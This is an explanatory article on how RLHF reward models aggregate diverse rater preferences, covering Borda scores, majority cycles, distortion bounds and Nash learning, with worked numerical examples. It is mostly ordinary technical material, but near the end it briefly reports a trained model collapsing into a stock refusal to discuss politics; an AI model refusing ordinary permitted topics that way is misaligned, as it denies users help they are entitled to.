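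Safety rules can conflict too. Some raters may reject an answer because it helps with a risky request, while others reject the refusal that replaces it. More rejections would then show how many raters are on each side, but they wouldn't produce an answer that both sides accept.

Cheng limits the claim similarly, accepting that helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions. The paper proposes using negative feedback for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. One of Duan and colleagues' experiments supports this division. When they added high-quality positive examples while training another small model, its harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

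To divide the work this way, a developer has to know whether a rater rejected each output because of an error or a difference in taste, and a thumbs-down doesn't record the reason.

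## Which voting rule does a reward model apply, and how much can raters lose by it?

A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores when data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model is free to give each answer any score. An and Du point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that training applies a voting rule even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

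### Why rewards follow Borda scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for raters who differ in ways the training data don't record. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments and give a short proof, which goes as follows when comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs.

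1. Each pair of answers y and z adds this amount to the loss: −P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z over y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)), where σ is the logistic function.
2. If r(y) rises slightly, the loss from that pair changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z). This is the share of raters the model predicts will prefer y, minus the share who do.
3. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can reduce the total loss, so these differences must add up to zero over all the alternatives to y. The predicted shares for y therefore have the same average as the actual shares, and the average of the actual shares is y's Borda score.
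4. Now take two answers, y and w, with r(y) greater than r(w). Against any other answer, the model predicts a larger share for y than for w, because σ always increases. When the two meet each other, it predicts more than half for y and less than half for w. So y has the higher predicted average, and by step 3 it also has the higher Borda score.

By the same reasoning, answers with equal rewards have equal Borda scores, so ranking answers by reward always gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The fit has to get each answer's average right, but it can be badly wrong about an individual pair.

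### When the majority's favourite loses

Suppose 100 raters judge three answers and always pick the one they rank higher.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | C |
| 49 | B | C | A |

A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both B and C by 51 to 49. Its Borda score is 0.51. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its score is the average of 0.49 and 1, or 0.745. C scores 0.245.

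The best Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward about 0.71 higher than A, and A a reward about 0.80 higher than C. It therefore predicts that 67% of raters prefer B to A, but only 49% do. If the base model was equally likely to write each answer, the trained model writes B 58% of the time and A 29% when lambda is 1. When lambda is 0.1, it is about 1,200 times as likely to write B as A.

This result looks like a failure to anyone who thinks a majority should prevail. In a similar example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people choosing a colour like blue best, but red has the highest Borda score. The paper calls this outcome counterintuitive.

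The reward model's preference for B can also be read as a good compromise, because nobody ranks B last, while 49 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrow majority support. They also mention the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

We can't tell from the rankings which reading is right. Suppose the 51 raters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is then 0.95 for B, the compromise, and 0.51 for A, so B is much better. But if the 51 value B at only 0.1 and the 49 value it at only 0.2, B's average falls to 0.15 while A's stays at 0.51, so A is much better. As long as raters always pick the answer they value more, the comparisons are the same in both cases.

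The 51 raters could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's Borda score would then fall to 0.49, and A would win with 0.51. C would score 0.50, only just behind A, although every rater considers it worse than B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites work by Kleine Buening and colleagues on the Median-of-MLEs, a fitting method that leaves raters with little to gain from false reports.

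### Strong feelings count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss of preference intensity with an invented company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, US financial aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms low-income students, who may not learn how they could afford college.

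Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and prefer an answer without the grant, and the other 20% prefer an answer with it. The reward gap is then 1.39. With lambda at 0.5, a model that used to mention the grant half the time will mention it about 6% of the time. If each high-income student gains 1 point from the omission and each low-income student loses 10, the average student loses 1.2 points. The reward would be the same whether each low-income student lost 1 point or 1,000.

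In this example each rater always makes the same choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a stronger preference picks the favoured answer more consistently, so comparisons carry some information about intensity. But the effect levels off, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which all raters value one answer at 0.5. A second answer is worth 1 to 90% of raters and −10 to the remaining 10%, who find it very offensive. The second answer has the lower average value, −0.1 against 0.5, yet it wins about 56% of comparisons.

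Another of their examples suggests that the answer with the highest Borda score isn't always a good compromise. A third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, against 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary has the highest Borda score, even though no group values it above 1, because it wins just over half of its comparisons against each of the others.

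If raters gave numerical scores instead, a reward model fitted by least squares would converge on the average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this and consider it an advantage of scores over comparisons. That advantage depends on a score of 4 meaning roughly the same thing to everyone, but the evidence from aesthetic judgments in an earlier section suggests that people use rating scales quite differently.

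Such averaging also happens when comparisons are made by different criteria. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters looked for helpful answers with others in which they looked for harmless ones. A reward model trained on both sets has no input showing which criterion applied to a given comparison, so it merges the two criteria by Borda score, as if they were two groups of voters.

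### Unwanted answers can decide the winner

In the 51 to 49 example, as with the three emails in the first section, B leads only because C is among the answers. If raters compare answers drawn at random, with A and B drawn equally often, B leads once C makes up more than 2% of the draws.

Shirali and colleagues give a case in which a third answer reverses the order of two others even though raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table below shows how two groups of equal size value answers D, E and F. Its Borda scores count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie.

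| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average value | Borda score without F | Borda score with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| E | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0.34 |

E has a higher average value than D and, without F, a very slightly higher Borda score. Adding F, which is nobody's favourite, gives D the higher Borda score, because both groups usually prefer D to F while group 1 usually prefers F to E. The trained model then favours D, even though nobody's preference between D and E has changed.

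The ranking also changes with how often each alternative is sampled. When the researchers changed F's value to 4 for both groups, raising F's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% moved D ahead of E. More data can't correct this, because the Borda score itself depends on those shares.

They found the same sensitivity in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each option and calculated which would win. The third option had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options changed the Borda winner. The exercise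 shows how the calculation behaves on realistic opinions, but it doesn't show that anyone was badly served, because the respondents were describing their own plans rather than judging answers for other people.

### Near-duplicates shift the scores

A language model often produces several versions of the same answer, which can affect the result in the same way. Suppose 70 raters rank A over B over C, and 30 rank B over C over A. The Borda scores are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.15 for C. The developer then adds a paraphrase of C, which raters treat like C, splitting evenly between the two. A still scores 0.70, but B now beats both C and its paraphrase unanimously, so its score rises to 0.77 and it overtakes A, even though 70% of raters prefer A to B.

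*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward modelling is sensitive to near-duplicates. It proposes weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other sampled answer. In the example, C and its paraphrase would each get about half of C's original weight, and A would lead again by 0.70 to 0.65.

This requires a way to measure how similar two answers are. Two refusals may be nearly identical by one measure even though a rater might see an important difference in tone. According to the paper, adding a similar answer can still be useful sometimes, because it can enlarge an unrepresentative set of samples.

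### How a majority vote changes the rule

Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many well-known systems have several raters judge a pair of answers and keep only the majority verdict, treating the minority verdicts as noise. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these majority verdicts follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote.

In the 51 to 49 example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A finishes first, which suits anyone who thought B's victory was a mistake. However, the labels are now the same for a 51 to 49 split as for a unanimous vote. They don't show that 49 raters put A last, and without a penalty on large rewards, training will keep widening the gap between A's reward and B's.

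*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects the Condorcet winner if a single rater labels each comparison. But the recorded majority on each pair is then one person's preference, which could easily differ from the population's majority. In the example, a rater drawn at random would prefer B to A 49% of the time.

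The voting rule also depends on the loss function. *Differential Voting* (2026) tests, on synthetic data, losses designed to reproduce Copeland's rule or Kemeny's, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise verdicts. A developer who keeps the percentage of raters preferring each output and uses the standard loss gets Borda scores, while one who first reduces each comparison to its majority verdict gets Copeland's rule, though both may regard this as a routine choice about data processing.

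### When everyone's preference loses

So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model calculates its scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of others. As a result, it may fail to score y above z even when every rater prefers y to z. Borda scores always put y higher if each rater has a consistent ranking, because anyone who prefers z to some other answer also prefers y to it.

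*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that reward models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features can't follow the Borda rule in general. According to Halpern and colleagues, it also shows that such a model can rank output z above output y even when every rater prefers y.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward depends only on an answer's length and its number of errors. Of 100 raters, 70 like longer answers and 30 like shorter ones. They all dislike errors, but so mildly that errors only matter when two answers have the same length. The raters compare every pair of these answers:

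- 100 words, no errors
- 100 words, one error
- 200 words, ten errors
- 600 words, no errors

Every comparison between answers of different lengths splits 70 to 30 in favour of the longer one. The only other comparison is between the two 100-word answers, and all 100 raters prefer the one without the error. But the best fit gives each error a weight of about +0.04, so the answer with the error gets the higher reward.

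The reason is that a 600-word answer beats a 100-word one by only 70 to 30, so the reward for each extra 100 words has to be small. That reward is too small to explain why the 200-word answer, with only 100 extra words, also wins by 70 to 30. The 200-word answer also stands out for its ten errors, and the fit improves if errors have a positive weight. The one unanimous comparison has little influence because its two answers differ by only one error.

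Real reward models are much more flexible than this, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Halpern and colleagues also say that unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they consider the failure important because every standard voting rule passes this test.

### How much can raters lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much raters can lose by a voting rule. It assumes that each rater gives each answer a value between 0 and 1. A method's **distortion** is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that raters could, at worst, get half the best achievable average value.

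They assume that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model based on that rater's own values, u(y) and u(z):

chance of preferring y to z = σ(kappa × (u(y) − u(z)))

Kappa measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. When kappa is 0, they pick at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick that answer. A rater who picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time has a kappa of about 4.6.

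Some loss is unavoidable, however many raters there are. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (kappa/2) × (1 + exp(−kappa)) / (1 − exp(−kappa))

The proof uses a population of raters that makes every comparison a tie. With kappa at 4.6, about 2.3% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group picks the special answer over any other 99% of the time, and the large group picks it slightly less than half the time, so raters overall pick it half the time.

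The special answer has an average value of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of each other answer. But the data don't show which answer is special, so a method can only guess, and if there are many answers it will almost certainly pick a worse one. The small group's preferences are 100 times as strong, but they shift the vote only about 43 times as much, because the logistic curve flattens out.

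Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that its answers win at least half the time against those of any other model, including the best possible one. The flattening of the curve can therefore make it worse than the best possible model by a factor of at most F, which is the minimum distortion.

Standard training has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, it chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. That answer does well against a randomly drawn alternative but may lose to the best answer, as B loses to A in the 51 to 49 example. The proof therefore compares the two answers indirectly, by comparing each with a random alternative. Each comparison can loosen the bound by a factor of F, so the distortion is at most F squared.

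| Kappa | Chance of preferring a worthless answer to a perfect one | Lowest possible guarantee (F) | Upper limit for standard training, no penalty (F²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for standard training lies between the two columns. Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always greater than F and that, when kappa is large, it is at least about kappa, which is roughly twice the distortion of Nash learning. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as standard RLHF.

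### When the penalty makes things worse

The gap between the methods widens when training penalizes drift from the base model. Nash learning's distortion is still at most F, measured against the best model that stays equally close to the base model. The distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with kappa.

The following example adapts their construction to a kappa of 4.6. One group makes up 5% of raters and the other 95%.

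| Answer | Value to the 5% | Value to the 95% | Average value | Share of answers in comparisons | Share of base model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1% | about half |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1% | about half |
| J | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 98% | almost none |

J is the best answer, but the base model almost never writes it, and the penalty outweighs the benefit of making it more likely. In practice, the choice is between G and H, and G is about four times as valuable on average.

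J appears in most of the comparisons, so the rewards of G and H depend mainly on how often each beats J. G beats J 5.0% of the time and H does so 5.9% of the time, because the small group nearly always prefers H to J. H gets the higher reward, so training shifts the model towards it. About 70% of raters would have preferred G to H, but hardly any comparisons include both. With kappa at 10 and a much smaller minority, the better answer can be more than 600 times as valuable as the one the model learns to write.

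These results assume that the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently at random. If the draws are correlated, so that some pairs are especially likely to be compared, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training has no upper limit for any kappa above zero. Different answers can then be compared against different sets of alternatives, and the fitted rewards no longer correspond to a single set of Borda scores. Nash learning keeps its guarantee even when the draws are correlated.

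Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same kind of fit, and it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues therefore worry that its top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average. They prove that this could happen but don't show that it has.

### The reply: match the comparisons to the base model

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exponential loss is not inherent in standard training. It attributes the loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the base model writes, as with J in the example above. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

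They analyse RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed range. In a case they consider representative, the distortion is proportional to kappa × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the base model's output. Because B is logarithmic, the distortion grows slowly as the mismatch between these frequencies increases. An answer that appears 100 times as often in the comparisons as in the base model's output requires a B of at least 4.6, and one that appears a million times as often requires at least 13.8.

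If the two frequencies match exactly, the distortion grows in proportion to kappa, and no method can guarantee slower growth. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers agree about the mathematics, so which result applies in practice depends on where the compared answers come from. In the procedure described in the first section, developers sample answers from the base model, so the reply's more favourable result applies. A developer who reuses an existing dataset may be training on answers that other models wrote, in proportions very different from the base model's. The risk then depends on the size of that mismatch.

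Even if the comparisons match the base model perfectly, the reply shows only that standard training is within a constant factor of the best guarantee. A factor of 3 would matter a great deal to users, even though distortion would still grow in proportion to kappa. Matching the comparisons to the base model also doesn't show how strongly raters feel. The population in which every comparison is a tie remains a problem for any method that sees one anonymous verdict per rater.

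### Worst cases and measured losses

Distortion is a worst-case measure, and real raters may be much easier to satisfy. In the population behind the lower bound, about 2% of raters care a hundred times as much as everyone else, and they all want the same answer. The proofs don't show how often real prompts divide people like this. The guarantees also assume that every rater has the same kappa and that values between 0 and 1 mean the same thing for everyone.

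Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the loss shrinks when people agree. Suppose giving everyone their favourite answer would deliver an average value of 0.9, while giving everyone the best single answer would deliver 0.8. The difference, 0.1, measures how much people's tastes conflict. With unlimited data, a Nash-trained model falls short of the best single answer by at most (F − 1) times this difference, so nothing is lost if everyone has the same favourite. In this example, with kappa at 4.6, the shortfall is at most about 0.13, and the distortion is at most 1.2 instead of 2.34.

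They also measured losses with people's ratings of four coffees. They used each person's ratings to simulate one comparison, trained on the comparisons, and calculated how well each group did from held-out ratings. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, so the group got about 78% of what its own best fixed choice would have given it. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08.

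These losses are far from catastrophic, though 22% is a lot for one group to lose under the method with the best worst-case guarantee. The simulated people chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the experiment tests how the methods combine preferences but not whether the model describes human choices. It also used only four options, all rated by everyone, whereas a chatbot can write answers that no rater has seen.

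## What happens when majorities run in a circle?

When majorities run in a circle, every answer loses to some other answer, so none is the natural winner. Suppose 100 raters compare three chatbot answers to a question about how to repot a houseplant. Answer A is brief, B is precise but dry, and C is long and friendly. The raters fall into three groups that care about different things.

| Raters | What they value most | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
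|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Brevity | A | B | C |
| 33 | Precision | B | C | A |
| 32 | Friendliness | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35, which makes a Condorcet cycle. Each rater's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, about two-thirds of the raters would prefer the same alternative.

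### How a reward model ranks a cycle

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its scores always rank the answers from highest to lowest. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, even though 65 of the 100 raters prefer C to A. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the three majorities.

As explained in the previous section, a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda scores. These are 0.51 for A, 0.505 for B and 0.485 for C, so A narrowly comes first. The fitted rewards are so close that the model predicts an almost even split in every comparison.

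| Comparison | Share of raters | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50.3% |
| B over C | 68% | 51.3% |
| C over A | 65% | 48.3% |

The average loss is 0.693, which to three decimal places is the same as predicting 50% every time. Matching all three shares would lower it to 0.636. The comparisons show three large majorities, but a developer who looked only at the rewards would think raters hardly cared which answer they got. The information is therefore lost when the developer fits the rewards.

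Small reward gaps can still have large effects. If the base model was equally likely to write each answer and lambda is 0.01, the trained model writes A 79% of the time and C about 0.1% of the time. The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer compares. If the developer never compares A with C, the reward model predicts from the other two comparisons that 81% of raters prefer A to C, when only 35% do. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that leaving out a different pair can rank a different answer first.

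### Why tallies can't show a cycle

A tally of rejections gives each answer one number, so it can't run in a circle either. If every rater rejects all but their favourite, A gets 65 rejections, B gets 67 and C gets 68. If the 33 raters who value precision had put A second instead of last, the tallies would be the same, but A would beat B by 67 to 33 and C by 68 to 32, so there would be no cycle.

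The rejection tallies don't give a stable order. If raters reject only their last choice, B has the fewest rejections (32), followed by A (33) and C (35).

Keeping each rater's approvals together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer counts a rater as preferring A to B if they approve of A but not B. Raters who approve of both answers cancel out, so

(approve A, not B) − (approve B, not A) = approvals of A − approvals of B

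Output A therefore beats output B exactly when A has more approvals. The majorities a developer can work out from approval ballots always follow the order of the approval totals, even if the raters' full rankings contain a cycle.

### How likely is a cycle in theory?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no comparison is tied, rewards can agree with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also estimates that about 6% of populations form a cycle when there are three answers and every mix of the six possible rankings is equally likely.

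The chance rises quickly with more answers. Suppose at least three raters each draw a ranking of n answers at random, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption "impartial culture". Liu and colleagues prove that

chance of a cycle ≥ 1 − c1 × exp(−c2 × n)

where c1 and c2 are positive constants. A simple case shows why. Three raters can rank three answers in 216 ways, of which 12 form a cycle, or 5.6%. Three hundred answers contain 100 separate trios, each with its own 5.6% chance, and the probability that none of them forms a cycle is only 0.3%.

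Raters don't rank answers purely at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. The bound still holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but its constants depend on those limits and on the number of raters. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

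This is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems. In the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers y to z is

weight(y) / (weight(y) + weight(z))

which is the Bradley–Terry model with r(y) equal to the logarithm of the weight. With enough raters, the majorities would follow the weights and a reward model would fit perfectly. The cycles appear because the number of raters stays fixed while the number of answers grows, so that some trio eventually forms a circle by accident. Nor do these models contain lasting groups like the three in the houseplant example, since every rater draws from the same distribution.

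A cycle also matters less if another answer beats every answer in it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so a developer who wants the best answer can ignore the other three. Under their assumptions, however, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero as answers are added. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

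### Preferences along a line

Cycles can't occur if raters disagree along only one dimension. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, which goes back to the economist Duncan Black in 1948. For example, there can be no cycle if answers differ only in length and each rater has an ideal length, liking answers less the further they are from it in either direction.

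If an odd number of raters are lined up by the length of their favourite answer, the middle rater's favourite, M, is the Condorcet winner. Against any longer answer, M gets the votes of everyone whose favourite is M or something shorter, which is more than half. It beats any shorter answer for the same reason. Removing M and repeating the argument gives the next answer, and so on until all the answers are in order.

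With three answers, the preferences fit on a line if at least one answer is nobody's last choice. In the original population that judged answers about running with a cold, nobody ranked R last, so there could be no cycle. In the houseplant example, though, each answer is the last choice of about a third of raters.

Real preferences don't have to fit a line perfectly to avoid a cycle. R led both its rivals by 70 to 30, so 19 raters could have switched sides in each comparison without changing the winner. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement, which suggests that many conflicts lie close to a line. A cycle is more likely when different raters judge by different qualities, such as brevity, precision and friendliness.

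It is hard to judge from real elections how often majority cycles occur. Most ballots ask for a single favourite, so the results wouldn't show a cycle among the voters. Liu and colleagues cite one 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real-world data, but that doesn't show how common they are.

### Have people's judgments of chatbots formed a cycle?

There is little evidence that people's judgments of model outputs form cycles, and most of it comes from Chatbot Arena. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 early conversations involving 20 models and found a cycle among three weak ones: GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and ChatGLM-6B. The rest of its ranking mostly agreed with the Arena's.

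That cycle could be the result of sampling error. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the average pair had only about 170 votes, and a share estimated from 170 votes has a standard error of nearly four percentage points.

Models can also form a cycle when raters agree about everything. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example that works like a set of trick dice. Suppose three models each write answers of three quality levels, equally often:

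- Model 1 writes answers of quality 2, 4 and 9.
- Model 2 writes answers of quality 1, 6 and 8.
- Model 3 writes answers of quality 3, 5 and 7.

All raters prefer the higher number, yet model 1 beats model 2 in five of the nine possible pairings of their answers, model 2 beats model 3 in five, and model 3 beats model 1 in five. A cycle among models therefore doesn't prove that there is a cycle among answers or that raters disagree.

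Reward gaps around any loop must add up to zero, because r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) cancel out. A developer can check this by converting each share p into its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which should equal the reward gap. In the houseplant example, the log odds are 0.71, 0.75 and 0.62, which add up to 2.08. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found a related pattern in 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, where the sums differed from zero by more than sampling error would explain.

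But a loop can fail this test without any majority cycle. In an example adapted from Xing's, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, yet the log odds around the loop add up to 2.0, almost as much as in the houseplant example. Xing attributes this to raters noticing some differences more easily than others, perhaps because one answer's mistake is obvious and another's is subtle. In that case, all the raters could share the same ranking. Pooling votes from different visitors and prompts could also produce this pattern.

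By contrast, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model head to head, in every Arena dataset it used. The datasets covered text, image generation, vision and search. There may still be cycles among the lower-ranked models.

None of these studies had the same people compare every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt. A developer would need such comparisons to find out whether cycles like the one in the houseplant example really occur.

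### Cycles that don't come from a group of raters

Many reported cycles arise within one person's judgments rather than from disagreement between people. A rater can judge in a circle by changing criteria from one comparison to the next, for instance, and Pásztor and colleagues cite work by Alós-Ferrer and others as evidence that people do judge in circles. This inconsistency may disappear if the rater thinks again.

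AI judges also form cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found non-transitive verdicts in all four trios of models it tested, whether the models were similar in ability or far apart. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models choose between items such as jokes and people in moral dilemmas. Random errors around a single ranking couldn't explain the cycles in their choices. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, as if one model contained a divided population. These results may matter to developers who use AI feedback, but they don't show that human raters form cycles.

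Measures of quality can also produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues treated each measure in a benchmark as a voter and looked for trios of models that beat one another in a circle. They found such trios in 51 of 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the most concise.

Pásztor and colleagues did something similar with the ratings in HelpSteer2, training one reward model for each of five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, simplicity and brevity. They then had the models vote on every pair among 20 answers to each prompt. The votes produced cycles for 57% of prompts, but the voters were five imperfect reward models rather than people. Among human raters, cycles might be common if different groups care about different qualities, and rare if most raters weigh all five in roughly the same way.

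### More detail doesn't remove a cycle

Adding features to a reward model can't solve the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a June 2026 paper, divides the avoidable loss into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the model's features don't distinguish between different answers. Agreement cost arises when no set of rewards fits the preferences that the features reveal.

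Suppose three answers, A, B and C, form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the reward model must give those two equal rewards, so it predicts an even split between them when the real split is two to one. Adding a feature that separates A from C removes the embedding loss. But the log odds around the loop add up to 2.08, and any set of rewards would make them add up to zero, so the model still does best by giving all three answers the same reward. The total loss is unchanged, and all of it is now agreement cost.

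The researchers tested this on simulated data and on people's preferences for jokes, types of sushi and chatbot dialogues. As they added detail, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they give as a reason not to make features as rich as possible. In principle, though, a model can ignore features that don't help, so extra detail shouldn't raise its best achievable loss. The rise may come from how they fitted the rewards. Agreement cost also measures any departure from the Bradley–Terry model, so these results don't show that people's preferences for jokes or dialogues formed majority cycles.

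### Nash learning from human feedback

The main response to cycles is to stop giving each answer a single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer trains a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. Its predictions can run in a circle because they don't have to be consistent with a single score for each answer.

The developer then looks for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible answers, that does as well as possible against its most successful rival:

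maximise over policies p: the minimum over rival policies q of P(p over q)

Here P(p over q) is the average share of raters who prefer an answer drawn from p to one drawn from q. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and no rival beats it more than half the time. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the base model, we can solve this for the houseplant example. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three answers. The policy has to win half the time against A and against B:

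0.50a + 0.33b + 0.65c = 0.5

0.67a + 0.50b + 0.32c = 0.5

Since the probabilities add up to one, the solution is 0.36 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.34 for C. This policy also wins half the time against C. Each answer's probability equals the winning margin between the other two. For example, B beats C by 36 percentage points, so A gets 0.36.

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Liu and colleagues prove that it involves chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other. If there is one, the lottery always picks it, however narrow the majorities.

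Nash learning therefore does less for minorities than its use of chance might suggest. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that when raters are almost evenly split between two answers, both Nash learning and ordinary reward learning always choose the answer that the slightly larger group prefers. They propose a method that gives each answer a probability closer to the share of raters who like it best. Pairwise comparisons don't fully determine those shares, so the method works with the range of populations that could have produced the data.

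The probabilities can also shift oddly when raters change their rankings. Suppose five of the 33 raters who put A last move it to first place. A's probability stays at 0.36, while B's falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and C's rises from 0.34 to 0.44, even though no rater ranks C higher than before.

### Does Nash learning work in practice?

Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the five reward models as voters. These voters preferred the Nash-trained model's answers to the original model's 72% of the time, compared with 59% for a model trained on a single reward. The Nash-trained model beat the single-reward model 61% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from the single-reward model having collapsed into repeating a stock refusal to discuss politics.

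Direct Nash Optimization, a method from Rosset and colleagues, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In each round, an answer's reward is the average share of raters who prefer it to the current model's answers. Training raises the probability of high-reward answers, and the next round recalculates the rewards. In the houseplant example, if the model starts writing mostly A, C wins more comparisons, so its reward goes up. The model may keep circling, but an average of the models from all the rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium.

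Calculating those averages takes a lot of compute, so the practical version uses a simpler method. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and a stronger model generates one more. An AI annotator scores every answer, and the developer uses DPO to train the model on pairs with a large enough difference in score.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) independently tested this version. It measured how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o's own, after correcting for length. Three rounds of training raised that rate from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The trained Llama model also scored higher than a Llama model almost nine times its size without this training.

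In a separate set of runs, leaving out the stronger model's answers lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. So did leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, and so did using only pairs in which the stronger model's answer won. Changing the number of the model's own answers from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points.

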